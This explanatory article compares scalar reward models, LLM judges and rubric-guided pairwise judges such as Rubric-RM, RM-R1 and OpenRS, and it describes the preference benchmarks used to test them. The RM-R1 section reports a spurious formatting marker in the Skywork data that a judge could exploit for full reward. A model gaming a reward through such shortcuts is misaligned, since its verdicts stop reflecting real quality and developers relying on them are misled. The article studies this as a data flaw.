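# Rubric-guided pairwise reward models against scalar reward models and LLM judges on preference benchmarks

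## What is a preference judge, and what are the three kinds?

A preference judge is a model that decides which of two responses to the same prompt is better. Developers of large language models use these judges in place of human raters, mostly in the later stages of training, when a model already writes fluent text but still has to learn which responses people prefer. Three kinds are in use. A scalar reward model gives each response a number, and the response with the higher number is preferred. An LLM judge is a language model that reads both responses and writes a verdict. A rubric-guided pairwise judge also reads both responses, and compares them against a written list of criteria for that prompt.

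Some tasks need no judge, because a program can run tests on a piece of code or check a sum against the known answer. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, that such checks don't work where there is no reference answer. A condolence letter, for example, can't be checked with a unit test. Human raters can compare two such letters, but this is slow and costs money. HH-RLHF, a well-known dataset of human comparisons, holds about 170,000 chats, according to *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Gao, Song and colleagues, 2024), but a training run keeps producing new responses that no rater has seen.

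The simplest use of a judge is best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N answers to one prompt and the judge picks the best. A developer can also run the judge before training to turn responses into preference pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected response. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains the model on those pairs without further scoring. Models now do much of this labelling, which people used to do. The preferences in the UltraFeedback dataset, for example, come from GPT-4. In reinforcement learning, the judge scores responses during training. The model writes a response, the judge gives it a reward, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to favour responses with higher rewards.

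The judge's mistakes pass into the model in each of these uses, but the requirements differ. Selection requires ranking many responses, while a preference pair requires only one comparison. Reinforcement learning requires repeated rewards, computed fast enough not to hold up the run.

### Scalar reward models

To build a scalar reward model (a scorer, for short), developers take a trained language model, remove the final layer that predicts the next word, and put in a small layer that outputs a single number. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, describe the standard recipe. Raters look at two responses to a prompt and mark the better one. The scorer learns to predict those choices through a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

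P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, and the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose response A scores 1.8 and response B scores 1.1. The difference is 0.7, and sigmoid(0.7) is about 0.67, so the scorer predicts that a rater would choose A about two times in three. If the scores were equal, the predicted probability would be 0.5.

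Training minimises the average of this loss over all the labelled pairs:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is about 0.40 if the rater in the example chose A and about 1.10 if the rater chose B. Reducing the average loss raises the scores of chosen responses and lowers those of rejected ones, with the strongest effect on pairs that the scorer ranks in the wrong order.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both doesn't change the result, so a score of 1.8 has no meaning by itself. Since the raters compared only responses to the same prompt, the loss doesn't tie scores on one prompt to scores on another.

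### Language models as judges

A plain LLM judge is a general-purpose language model that needs no new layer and no preference data. Someone gives it an instruction ("decide which of these two answers is better"), the prompt and both responses, then reads its reply. The format of the reply varies. *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses one field for a step-by-step rationale and another, "better_answer", for the verdict. Ye and colleagues then trained their judge, but the same format works with an untrained one.

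A reasoning judge is a language model trained to work through the comparison in writing before giving a verdict. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) first fine-tuned a model on reasoning written by stronger models, then applied reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 if the final verdict matched the human label and −1 if it did not. Because the reward depends only on the verdict, good reasoning is rewarded only to the extent that it leads to more correct verdicts.

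A scorer gives each response a numerical score, and a larger gap between two scores indicates more confidence in the prediction, so a gap of 3 indicates more confidence than a gap of 0.1. Both kinds of language-model judge usually output text instead, ending in "A" or "B".

They also differ in randomness. A scorer does no sampling, so it gives the same response the same number every time, apart from tiny numerical effects. A language model normally draws each word from a probability distribution, so a second run can end in a different verdict. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, to judge each of 29 pairs of responses 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority for their pair. The median was much lower, 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, so most pairs were fairly stable and a minority came close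 to an even split. The average is probably higher than in everyday use, because Yagubyan deliberately picked pairs of nearly equal quality. He also shuffled the order of the two responses between runs, so some of the flips may come from the order rather than chance. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, which in theory removes the randomness, reduced the flips but did not eliminate them.

Judges also differ in speed. A scorer only has to read each response once, while a language model that explains itself must also generate its explanation word by word, and a reasoning judge's explanation can run to pages. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OpenRubrics*, timed several trained judges on 100 prompts. The fastest, a 7-billion-parameter model called JudgeLRM, took 26 seconds, and the slowest, a 14-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, took 382. They did not time a scalar reward model.

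### Rubrics and rubric-guided judges

A rubric is a list of criteria, written by a person or a model, that a good response to a given prompt should meet. *OpenRubrics* defines a rubric for prompt x as a set of criteria c₁ to cₖ, each describing one aspect of quality, such as factual correctness or style. The judge takes the prompt, the two responses and the whole set of criteria, and returns a preference for one response. Liu and colleagues separate hard rules, which restate explicit demands in the prompt, from principles, which describe more general qualities such as a consistent tone.

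One test case shows the difference. The prompt asks for a vivid and unique character, with strong imagery and creative language, in fewer than two paragraphs. Response A is a single paragraph about a powerful woman with piercing eyes. Response B opens with a fierce young woman, moves to what looks like a quiz question in a second paragraph, and then starts a third about a character named Lily. The human label is A.

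A scalar reward model would give each response in this pair a number. Suppose it gave A 1.1 and B 1.8 (the numbers are invented, as Liu and colleagues ran no scorer on this case). It would wrongly prefer B, and the scores would not show whether the paragraph limit had affected the verdict.

A plain LLM judge would return a verdict, perhaps with a sentence or two of explanation. The actual outputs of two reasoning judges give more specific reasons. RRM-7B, another 7-billion-parameter model, wrote that both responses stayed within the limit and chose B as more detailed. JudgeLRM chose B as more vivid. Both were wrong, but anyone who counts the paragraphs can see that RRM-7B's claim about the limit is false.

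Rubric-RM, the judge that Liu and colleagues built, works in two steps. In this example, it first wrote eight criteria from the prompt alone. Three were hard rules, including "Be fewer than two paragraphs", and five were principles, such as sensory language and a consistent tone. It then checked the two responses against these criteria, found that B broke the paragraph rule, and chose A. Liu and colleagues selected this example to show their system at its best, so it illustrates the format but is not evidence about accuracy.

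The kinds overlap. RM-R1, for example, is a rubric-guided judge on some prompts and an ordinary reasoning judge on others. Its instructions tell the model to sort each prompt into "chat" or "reasoning". For a chat prompt, it writes a rubric with weighted criteria and compares the responses against it. For a maths or coding problem, it writes no rubric, solves the problem itself and checks the responses against its own solution. Chen and colleagues class RM-R1 as a reasoning reward model, while *CDRRM* (2026), a later paper on rubric generation, classes it as rubric-based. Chen and colleagues also list DeepSeek-GRM, a judge that writes its own principles before its critique, under reasoning models, but *CDRRM* lists a version of it under generative models, separate from the rubric-based group. A claim that rubric-based judges beat the other kinds can therefore depend on which classification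 is used.

### Pointwise and pairwise judging

A pointwise judge looks at each response alone, while a pairwise judge looks at two side by side. Most scorers are pointwise and the rubric-guided judges above are pairwise, but either kind can work either way. A language model can mark a single response out of ten, and a scorer can take in both responses and output one number for the pair. Ye and colleagues trained scorers of both types on the same data and found almost no difference. On text-writing tasks, for instance, the pointwise version agreed with the human label on 69.4% of pairs and the pairwise version on 69.2%.

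The choice seems to matter more with language-model judges. Yagubyan also had his two judges score every response out of ten, 50 times each. The average gap between the two responses in a pair was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, and neither judge's scores significantly favoured one side overall. Yet the same models still picked winners when they saw the responses together. Yagubyan concludes that a forced choice can produce a winner even when the responses barely differ. The scoring could also have hidden small but real differences, because the responses averaged 9.3 and 9.4, near the top of the scale. With only 29 pairs, it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

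Pairwise judging gives no score that holds beyond the pair, and its verdicts can be inconsistent. A judge can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. This is a failure of transitivity, and no ranking of the three responses agrees with all three verdicts. Pointwise scores cannot form such a cycle because numbers can always be ranked, but the resulting order can still be wrong.

How often cycles occur depends on the judge. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had judges compare the answers that sets of three models gave to the same instructions. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, preferences were inconsistent on 4% to 8% of the instructions, with the highest rate where the three models were about equally good. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23% whichever models they compared. Both judges are now old. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing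 LLM Judge Reliability*, tested four somewhat newer ones on summaries of 30 documents. When the judges compared the summaries for coherence, 0.8% to 4.1% of triples formed a cycle, depending on the judge, compared with the 25% expected from random verdicts.

Gupta and Kumar put more weight on the share of documents with at least one cycle. It was between a third and a half for coherence, and reached two thirds for fluency with one judge. The problem is much smaller than it sounds, because each document had eight summaries and therefore 56 possible triples. If just 1% of triples are cycles, that already comes to about one cycle for every two documents. Still, anyone who wants the best of eight summaries of a particular document has to deal with these cycles.

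The usual workaround is a tournament. Xu and colleagues compared every model with every other and fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the results, using the same formula that trains a scorer to turn pairwise verdicts into a single ranking. Their ranking matched that of Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard built on human votes, slightly better than one based on comparisons with a single fixed opponent (a rank correlation of 96.4% against 95.0%). But a full tournament needs many comparisons. Ranking sixteen responses to one prompt takes sixteen scores with a scorer and 120 comparisons with a full round of pairwise matches. A knockout needs only fifteen comparisons, but if the top responses form a cycle, the winner depends on how the responses are paired.

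### The case for each kind

Scorers are fast and simple. They need one short pass per response, they output a number that a reinforcement-learning optimiser can use directly, and the only labels they need are human choices between two responses. The main complaint is that nobody can see what the number is based on. Chen and colleagues call these models opaque and suspect that this limits them on comparisons that require real reasoning. Ye and colleagues add that a scorer picks up whatever regularities its data contain, so if the preferred responses are mostly the longer ones, it will probably learn to favour length. But two reasoning judges chose the longer text in the paragraph case, so this fault is not unique to scorers.

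The argument for prompted judges is that they are flexible. A developer who wants a stricter standard on medical advice can rewrite the instruction in a minute, whereas a scorer would need new labels and another round of training. The developer can also swap in a better language model on the day it comes out. The drawbacks are cost, randomness, and explanations of uneven quality. Chen and colleagues find that the reasoning of untrained judges is often superficial, so they argue for training it.

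People can inspect a rubric's criteria before the judge gives a verdict. They can remove a silly item or add a missing one, and a developer can store the rubric and reuse it for every response to that prompt. In their survey, Liu and colleagues warn that if a rubric omits an important requirement or includes an irrelevant one, the verdict can mislead, however fluent the text around it. For example, without the paragraph rule, most of the remaining items in Rubric-RM's list of eight concern imagery, originality and tone, and JudgeLRM had chosen the wrong response on much the same grounds.

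## How does a rubric-guided pairwise judge reach its verdict?

A rubric-guided judge needs criteria and a way to turn them into a choice between two responses. Three published designs handle these steps differently, so a result for one may not apply to the others. Rubric-RM writes its criteria before it sees either response. RM-R1 reads both responses, then writes its criteria and verdict in a single text. OpenRS, which Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) present in *Open Rubric System*, lists the differences between the responses, gives a separate verdict on each criterion and combines these verdicts by ordinary arithmetic.

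### Rubric-RM: criteria from the prompt alone

Rubric-RM starts from preference pairs that Liu and colleagues drew from existing datasets. They call the labels human preferences, but some come from models or automatic checks. For UltraFeedback, where the preferences come from GPT-4, they took the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected. For one set of instruction-following prompts, a response counted as chosen if it passed every automatic check. For science and medical questions, they had several open models write answers and used two scalar reward models to pick the best and the worst, so Rubric-RM's standard for a good answer comes partly from models that score answers.

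Next, a language model writes the rubrics. It receives a prompt with a chosen and a rejected response, and the instructions identify which is which. Liu and colleagues call this contrastive rubric generation. The model first lists every explicit demand in the prompt, such as a word limit, as a hard rule. It then notes concrete reasons why the chosen response is better and rewrites each as a principle that could apply to any response. In an example from the instructions, the model may note as a working step that the chosen response "correctly stated that Zeus is a myth", but it may not include this in the rubric. It would have to replace the note with something like "The response separates fact from legend" (an invented item, in the required format).

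This ban on specifics stops the rubric from simply describing the winning response, but it also excludes facts. For a question about a drug, the rubric can include dose accuracy as a criterion but can't state the correct dose, so the judge has to rely on its own knowledge.

Some of these rubrics will be bad, so Liu and colleagues filter them. A model judges the same pair again, with the rubric but without the label, and they drop the rubric if the verdict disagrees with the label. Some prompts come with a ranked list of responses instead of one pair. For these, they keep the rubric only if the model uses it to judge at least half of all the pairs in the list correctly, and only the correctly judged pairs go into the training data. For example, four ranked responses make six pairs. If the model judges four of them correctly, the accuracy is 0.67, so the rubric passes and those four pairs stay.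 If it judges only two correctly, the accuracy is 0.33 and they drop all six.

The filter is a fairly weak test of a rubric. If each rubric is tested on a single pair, a judge that ignored the rubrics and guessed at random would still pass about half of them, and a competent judge would get the easy pairs right with a useless rubric or none. The filter removes rubrics that lead to a wrong verdict, but it doesn't show whether the remaining ones affected the verdict. It also skews the training data towards pairs that the filtering model could already judge. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the surviving rubrics may still carry the biases of the models and datasets behind them.

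It isn't entirely clear which model does the filtering. Liu and colleagues describe a single model that writes the rubric and judges in their method section, but in the appendix they list GPT-4.1-Mini as the rubric writer and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite as the judge. Using two models would make the check slightly better, because the judge would have to work from another model's wording.

Liu and colleagues use the filtered data to fine-tune two separate copies of a small open model, Qwen-3-8B (they also made a version with the 4-billion-parameter model). One copy, the rubric writer, receives only the prompt and learns to reproduce the filtered rubric. The other, the judge, receives the prompt, both responses and the rubric, and learns to reproduce the written judgment from the filtering step, including the reasons. Both learn only by imitation, without reinforcement learning.

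Writing the rubric is harder than judging with it, because the small model that writes it is given only the prompt. The large model that wrote its training examples was also given both responses and the preference label. The small model has to learn what usually separates good from bad answers to a given kind of prompt and turn that into a rubric.

At test time, the writer model first produces a rubric from the prompt. Its sampling temperature is zero, so the rubric should be almost the same on every run. The judge model then reads the rubric with the two responses and picks one. Liu and colleagues run the judge at a temperature of 0.7, so it can reach different verdicts on the same pair even when the rubric is the same.

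The judge learned a three-phase routine from instructions. It first picks a "gatekeeper", the most important criterion that anyone can check objectively, such as a word limit or a required file format, but not "be creative". It then checks each response in turn against the criteria, citing evidence, and finally names a winner.

In the character-description case from the previous section, Rubric-RM treated the limit of fewer than two paragraphs as the most verifiable constraint and checked it first. This made vividness and detail matter less, though Response B may well have been stronger on both.

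How the judge should weigh the other criteria is less clear. It is supposed to determine the winner "using these simple rules", but no rules follow in the printed version of the instructions. If the gatekeeper doesn't decide the winner, for instance because both responses pass it, the judge has to form an overall impression from its itemised notes on the remaining criteria.

A second case from Liu and colleagues shows how much the method depends on the criteria in the rubric. The prompt asks whether capturing carbon from the air is a significant financial venture, and asks for a quote from a recent source, its publication date, a short summary and the economic implications. Two small versions of RM-R1 chose response A. One output stated that B's quote had no publication date, although B gives 16 May 2024. Rubric-RM generated five hard rules and five principles, used the requirement for an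 explicit opinion as the gatekeeper criterion, and correctly chose B.

This rubric's first rule mentions carbon capture by name despite the ban on topic-specific items, so the trained writer doesn't always follow its instructions. The rubric also requires a quotation and a date, but no item requires the quotation to be genuine. A response with an invented quote and a plausible date could therefore satisfy all five hard rules.

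### RM-R1: rubric and verdict in one text

RM-R1, developed by Chen and colleagues, is a single model that classifies the prompt, evaluates the responses and gives its verdict in one output. It writes a rubric only for prompts it classifies as chat. For reasoning prompts, it solves the problem itself and judges the responses against its solution, so a mistake in that solution can make it reject a correct response.

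Some prompts could fit either class. The instructions put anything that needs "domain knowledge" under reasoning, but factual conversation and safety questions under chat. One of Chen and colleagues' test cases asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, which is a factual question that also needs medical knowledge. RM-R1 classified it as chat and therefore wrote a rubric.

The rubric weights accuracy at 40%, comprehensiveness at 30%, clarity at 20% and helpfulness at 10%. RM-R1 wrote that accuracy had the top weight because correct information is crucial in medicine. It then marked response A down for listing symptoms it called untypical, including "vision loss", and chose B, which was the correct verdict. The objection to vision loss is debatable, since sickle-cell disease can damage the retina. An otherwise similar model, which Chen and colleagues had trained by reinforcement learning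 without first showing it good examples, described A as comprehensive and well organised and chose it. This is a single hand-picked case, but it illustrates how a weighted rubric is supposed to put correct content ahead of a tidy list.

RM-R1's final "A" or "B" is one overall judgment, as with Rubric-RM. The instructions never ask for a score on each criterion, so the percentage weights aren't used to calculate the verdict. They show each criterion's stated importance and may influence the text that follows.

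RM-R1 sees both responses before it writes the rubric. This lets it choose criteria that fit the comparison, but it could also choose criteria that support a response it already favours. For example, a model that prefers the longer of two medical answers could give comprehensiveness a 40% weight and write a fluent justification for it. The output would not show whether the preference or the criteria came first.

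For distillation, the first stage of training, Chen and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write its reasoning and verdict for just under 9,000 preference pairs, about 12% of their training data, as examples for RM-R1 to imitate. About a quarter of the verdicts were wrong, mostly on harder chat prompts. For these, Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 the faulty reasoning and the correct answer, and o3 wrote a new version that ended correctly. Because o3 had the correct answer before it wrote the reasoning, RM-R1 may have learned some habits of after-the-fact justification, although they did not test for that.

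The second stage is reinforcement learning on about 64,000 further examples. The model writes seven judgments of the same pair, and each earns +1 or −1 for its verdict. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares each judgment with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose five of the seven judgments are right. The mean reward is 3/7, or about 0.43, and the standard deviation is about 0.90. Each right judgment gets an advantage of about 0.63 and each wrong one about −1.58, so training makes the text of the right judgments somewhat more likely and the text of the wrong ones much less likely. If all seven are right or all seven are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the pair. A separate penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

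Because the reward depends only on the verdict, the quality of the labels matters, and Chen and colleagues found a serious flaw in theirs. In about 30% of the Skywork preference dataset, the rejected responses consistently contained a stray chat-formatting marker that the accepted ones lacked. A judge could have learned to earn full reward by looking for the marker, whatever criteria its rubric listed, so they removed that part of the data.

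To measure what each ingredient adds, Chen and colleagues trained several versions of a 32-billion-parameter model and tested them on RewardBench, Lambert and colleagues' preference benchmark. Adding the instruction to sort prompts raised accuracy on the reasoning part from 94.2% to 96.3% but lowered it on the ordinary chat part from 93.0% to 92.3%. Adding distillation raised the overall average from 90.8% to 91.4% but lowered reasoning accuracy to 95.2%. Differences this small could easily shift in another training run. Distillation seems to help more clearly with training stability. In a comparison on a 14-billion-parameter model, reward rose smoothly during reinforcement learning with distillation, but without it, training became unstable near the end and reward dropped sharply.

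RM-R1 also uses rubrics on chat prompts, so when Liu and colleagues test Rubric-RM against it, they are often comparing two ways of using a rubric. The result is therefore little evidence of whether judging with a rubric works better than judging without one.

Chen and colleagues built some versions of RM-R1 on ordinary instruction-following models and others on models that had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. The DeepSeek-based versions skip the distillation stage, and the prompt printed for them contains only instructions to compare impartially and give a verdict, with no mention of rubrics or sorting. These versions may still write criteria unprompted, but calling the whole family rubric-based would be an overstatement.

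### OpenRS: differences first, arithmetic last

Jia and colleagues use a general language model as their judge, without training it, and put all their requirements into text. This keeps the flexibility of a plain LLM judge. The central text is a fixed guideline for writing rubrics, which they call a meta-rubric. It covers familiar qualities such as accuracy, clear organisation and a respectful tone, but also empathy and a "surprise factor" for unexpected insights. The surprise factor is a matter of taste, and users with a simple factual question, such as a train time, may not want it.

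The judge receives the guideline, the prompt and both responses together. It first sets red lines for the question, such as facts that a response must not get wrong or instructions that it must not break. It then looks for one to five decisive differences between the two responses. It is instructed not to begin by imagining a good answer. It writes the criteria only after finding these differences, basing them mainly on the differences and using the guideline as a source of ideas, and gives each criterion a weight.

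For every criterion, the judge gives a verdict between −2 and 2. A 2 means that the first response is clearly better on this point, −2 that it is clearly worse, and 0 that there is no difference. A program outside the model then computes a weighted average, with w for the weights and v for the verdicts:

score = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₖvₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Suppose the criteria are accuracy with weight 3, brevity with weight 2 and tone with weight 1. The first response is much more accurate (2), a little too long (−1) and equal in tone (0). Its score is (3 × 2 + 2 × (−1) + 1 × 0) / (3 + 2 + 1) = 4/6, or about 0.67, so it wins. If accuracy had weight 1 and tone weight 3, the numerator would be 2 − 2 + 0 = 0, and the result would be a tie. The language model sets both the weights and the per-criterion scores, so the result depends on its judgment.

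Jia and colleagues run the procedure twice, swapping the order of the responses the second time, to guard against position bias, a tendency to favour a response because of where it appears. If the two runs pick different winners, the system returns "Same" instead of a preference.

In a plain average, several small advantages can outweigh one serious failure. In the character description example, with invented scores, equal weights and positive numbers favoring A, response A wins clearly on the paragraph limit (2), while B is slightly better on four points of style (−1 each). The average is (2 − 4) / 5 = −0.4, so B wins even though it broke an explicit instruction.

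OpenRS handles this with a veto. When one response crosses a red line and the other doesn't, OpenRS instructs the judge to score that criterion 100 or −100, far outside the normal scale. In the example, the average becomes (100 − 4) / 5 = 19.2 and A wins easily. The veto works much like Rubric-RM's gatekeeper, but it is applied as a score. If the model triggers it by mistake, for example by miscounting the paragraphs, the wrongly penalized response loses however well it does on the other criteria.

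For reinforcement learning, Jia and colleagues add checks run by ordinary programs, which can count words or test a format without a language model. Each check adds a fixed bonus if the response passes and subtracts the same amount if it fails. A program should count more reliably than a judge, but these checks work only for requirements that someone can turn into code.

Experts wrote the first version of the guideline, and Jia and colleagues improved it by automated search. One language model proposes edits that add, delete or change a criterion. The judge, a much larger model called Qwen3-235B, applies each edited guideline to about 2,000 pairs with human labels, and the guideline's grade is the share of correct verdicts. Each round tests 32 candidates and keeps the best four, which takes about 64,000 judgments, not counting any repeats in the opposite order. The editing model receives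 only the grades, not the pairs, which makes it harder to write rules for particular examples. It is also trained with reinforcement learning to propose better edits over time.

The judge is untrained in the sense that its parameters never change, but the 2,000 labels still influence its verdicts through the guideline. Jia and colleagues state that these labeled pairs do not overlap with the four benchmarks they test on. For everyday Chinese conversations, they also had people study the judge's mistakes on a small set of similar examples and approve changes to the guideline.

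### What the OpenRS ablations found

An ablation removes or changes one part of a system to see how much that part contributes. Jia and colleagues ran their ablation with Qwen3-235B as the judge. The table gives the results on two benchmarks, RewardBench 2 and the Chinese part of PPE Preference. Each RewardBench 2 item has one good response and several worse ones, and the judge succeeds only if it prefers the good response to all the others. The Chinese part of PPE Preference has about 1,200 response pairs with votes from Chatbot Arena users.

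| Version of OpenRS | RewardBench 2 (%) | PPE Preference, Chinese (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 90.7 | 82.3 |
| Without the step that lists differences | 88.9 | 80.6 |
| Rubric written from the prompt alone | 86.2 | 75.5 |
| Each response scored on its own (pointwise) | 86.1 | 76.2 |
| First version of the guideline, before the search | 85.4 | 74.6 |

Restoring the first version of the guideline causes the largest drop, 5.3 points on RewardBench 2. Jia and colleagues left the rest of the prompt unchanged, so the drop comes from the guideline's wording. A good part of OpenRS's gain therefore depends on the search over labelled examples. Some of that gain may be specific to Qwen3-235B, because the same model graded the candidates during the search and served as the judge in the test.

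The results also separate the two parts of the difference step, which are seeing the responses when writing criteria and listing how they differ. A judge that sees the responses but doesn't list their differences scores 88.9% on RewardBench 2, 2.7 points more than with a rubric written from the prompt alone. Listing the differences adds another 1.8 points. On the Chinese pairs, the gains are 5.1 and 1.7 points. Seeing the responses seems to matter more than listing their differences. The benefit of the list is also less certain, because 1.7 points is about 20 of the 1,200 Chinese pairs, and Jia and colleagues report a single figure for each version, without error bars.

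The advantage of pairwise over pointwise judging depends on the material. It is 4.6 points on RewardBench 2 and 6.1 on the Chinese pairs, where people often vote on taste. On JudgeBench, a set of hard questions in areas such as maths and coding, it is only 0.7 points (91.6% against 90.9%), and the pairwise version without the difference step scores 88.5%, below the pointwise version. This may be because a judge can recognise a wrong answer without a comparison, while a slightly dull paragraph is easier to spot next to a livelier one.

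These gaps may be overestimates. The search improved the guideline for judging pairs, but the pointwise and prompt-only versions used it for a task it was not tuned for. Tuning a guideline for each version might narrow the gaps.

The prompt-only version also can't represent Rubric-RM, because their rubric writers differ in training, although both write the rubric before seeing the responses. Rubric-RM's writer was trained for this task on rubrics that another model had derived from real contrasts, while the ablation used a model without that training. Rubric-RM might improve if its writer could see the responses, but this table doesn't show whether it would.

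### Three design choices

The designs differ on three choices, and each involves a trade-off.

| Design | Does the rubric writer see the two responses? | Is the judge trained? | How does the verdict come about? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-RM | No, only the prompt | Yes, by imitation | One overall judgment in text |
| RM-R1, on chat prompts | Yes | Yes, by imitation and reinforcement learning, or by reinforcement learning alone | One overall judgment in text |
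| OpenRS | Yes | No, but its guideline is tuned on labels | Weighted average, computed outside the model |

A rubric writer that sees the responses can pick criteria on which they actually differ. If both are polite and one contains a false date, a criterion about politeness doesn't help distinguish them. But the judge may form a preference on first reading and then pick criteria to match it. Jia and colleagues concede that listing differences first reduces this risk without removing it. A rubric written from the prompt alone can't favour either response in this way, though it may miss the false date if nothing in the prompt suggests that dates matter.

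Writing the rubric without seeing the responses also saves computation and keeps the criteria consistent. To find the best of sixteen responses in a knockout, Rubric-RM needs one rubric for all fifteen comparisons. OpenRS generates a new rubric for every pair and another when it swaps the order, so it would need thirty. Its criteria can also change between comparisons, so response A might beat B on a rubric that stresses accuracy, while B beats C on one that stresses tone. This could make the cycles described in the previous section more likely, although Jia and colleagues did not measure how often they occur. Cycles can still occur with a shared rubric.

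Training the judge makes it possible to use a small model. Rubric-RM's two models have eight billion parameters each, while OpenRS does best with a 235-billion-parameter judge. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that OpenRS is limited by the ability of its underlying model, and that small judges struggle most to verify precise instructions. But because the OpenRS judge never trains on preference pairs, it can't learn to look for a stray marker in them, so it avoids at least the direct form of the problem that Chen and colleagues found in the Skywork data.

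Combining the criterion verdicts outside the model makes the overall verdict easy to audit. Anyone can inspect the criterion verdicts, change a weight and recompute the result, which isn't possible with an overall judgment in prose. The effect on accuracy is less clear. The same model produces all the criterion verdicts in one pass, so it could settle on a winner early and assign scores to match. None of the ablations tests whether combining the verdicts outside the model helps. That would require a version of OpenRS with the same differences and criteria in which the judge names the winner at the end.

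Other methods combine the choices differently. According to Jia and colleagues, *Auto-Rubric* (Xie and colleagues, 2025) infers general-purpose criteria from a small sample of human preferences. These criteria are written before the test prompt and responses are available. Jia and colleagues ran this method with the same untrained judge as OpenRS, but with pointwise scoring. They object that criteria derived from chosen and rejected examples, as in Auto-Rubric and Rubric-RM, can pick up the quirks of whoever chose. Their own guideline is also subject to this problem, since they selected it for agreement with human labels.

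In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Ran Xu, Tianci Liu and colleagues, some of whom also worked on Rubric-RM, use reinforcement learning to train the rubric writer and the judge in turns. This addresses a gap in the original Rubric-RM, which trains the writer to imitate good rubrics but gives it no feedback on whether its own rubrics help its judge.

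## What do the preference benchmarks measure?

A preference benchmark contains prompts, each with two or more responses and a label that marks one response as better. A judge's preference accuracy is the share of items on which it picks the response labelled as better. Accuracy therefore measures agreement with the labels, which are produced in different ways. In some sets, a person voted for the response they liked. In others, a program compared the final answer with a known solution, or tested whether the response met a constraint such as a word limit. Some benchmark makers also deliberately add mistakes to responses.

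RewardBench mixes several kinds of label. Lambert and colleagues assembled its 2,985 pairs largely from older test sets and sorted them into four sections. Most of the 358 Chat pairs compare a stronger model's response with a weaker model's, such as GPT-4-Turbo's with the small Alpaca 7B's. Chat Hard has 456 pairs, including many trick cases in which the worse response looks polished but answers the wrong prompt. In most of the 740 Safety pairs, the better response refuses a harmful request. In the other 250, it answers a harmless question that only sounds dangerous, so a judge that always favours refusals gets about two thirds of the section right. The 1,431 Reasoning pairs compare working code with buggy code, or a human solution to a maths problem with a model's faulty one.

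People verified these pairs, but a judge can still pick the right response for the wrong reason. On Chat, it can favour the style of the stronger model. On the maths pairs, it could favour text that reads as if a person wrote it, without checking the steps. In several later benchmarks, one model wrote both responses, which removes most of these clues.

### Human taste

One part of PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations) consists entirely of human votes. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) took 16,038 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where a user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes. The votes come from 6,120 people, who wrote in more than 121 languages and compared 20 models.

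Nobody checks whether a voter is right. This doesn't matter for a birthday poem, because the benchmark is meant to measure the voter's taste. But 2,564 of the prompts involve maths, and there a voter may well choose a tidy wrong answer. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) argue in *JudgeBench* that on hard questions human raters can favour answers that look plausible or are just longer.

People can also agree on what two responses are like and still prefer different ones. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 21 language-model judges and 50,013 response pairs from 17 public datasets. Each judge chose an overall winner and, separately, which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity or detail. On one pair about a home workout, 19 judges split 8 to 11 on the winner, but all 19 found response B more specific, and all 18 that gave a stable answer about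 insight found A more insightful.

Seven human raters showed the same pattern on 21 hand-picked cases. Two raters agreed on the winner 57.6% of the time, but on individual attributes 92.8% of the time. Cao and colleagues chose these cases because models disagreed on them, so we can infer little from the first figure about ordinary pairs. The results still show why a label based on taste can be hard to predict, since a judge may see everything the voter saw but weigh it differently.

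HelpSteer3, a preference dataset from Nvidia, also has labels from human annotators. RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness, and according to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) it contains both pairs and longer lists from which a judge must pick the best response. Its prompts come from real users, but its labels come from a language model judge (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, *RewardBench 2*, 2025). A high score on RMB therefore shows agreement with another model's judgments, which may not match the preferences of the people who wrote the prompts.

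### Verified correctness

JudgeBench minimises the role of taste by pairing correct responses with incorrect ones. Tan and colleagues took hard questions with known answers from existing exams, puzzle collections and coding contests, and had GPT-4o answer each one several times. They kept only the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and paired a correct response with an incorrect one for each. This gave 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on maths and 42 on coding.

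GPT-4o wrote both responses, so they look much alike, and the judge has to find the mistake. In practice this comes close to solving the problem. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions on its own and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly. The two abilities match less closely within subjects. Models judged maths better than they solved it, while every model tested was better at solving coding problems than at judging them. A judge given a rubric that puts correctness first still has to find the mistake.

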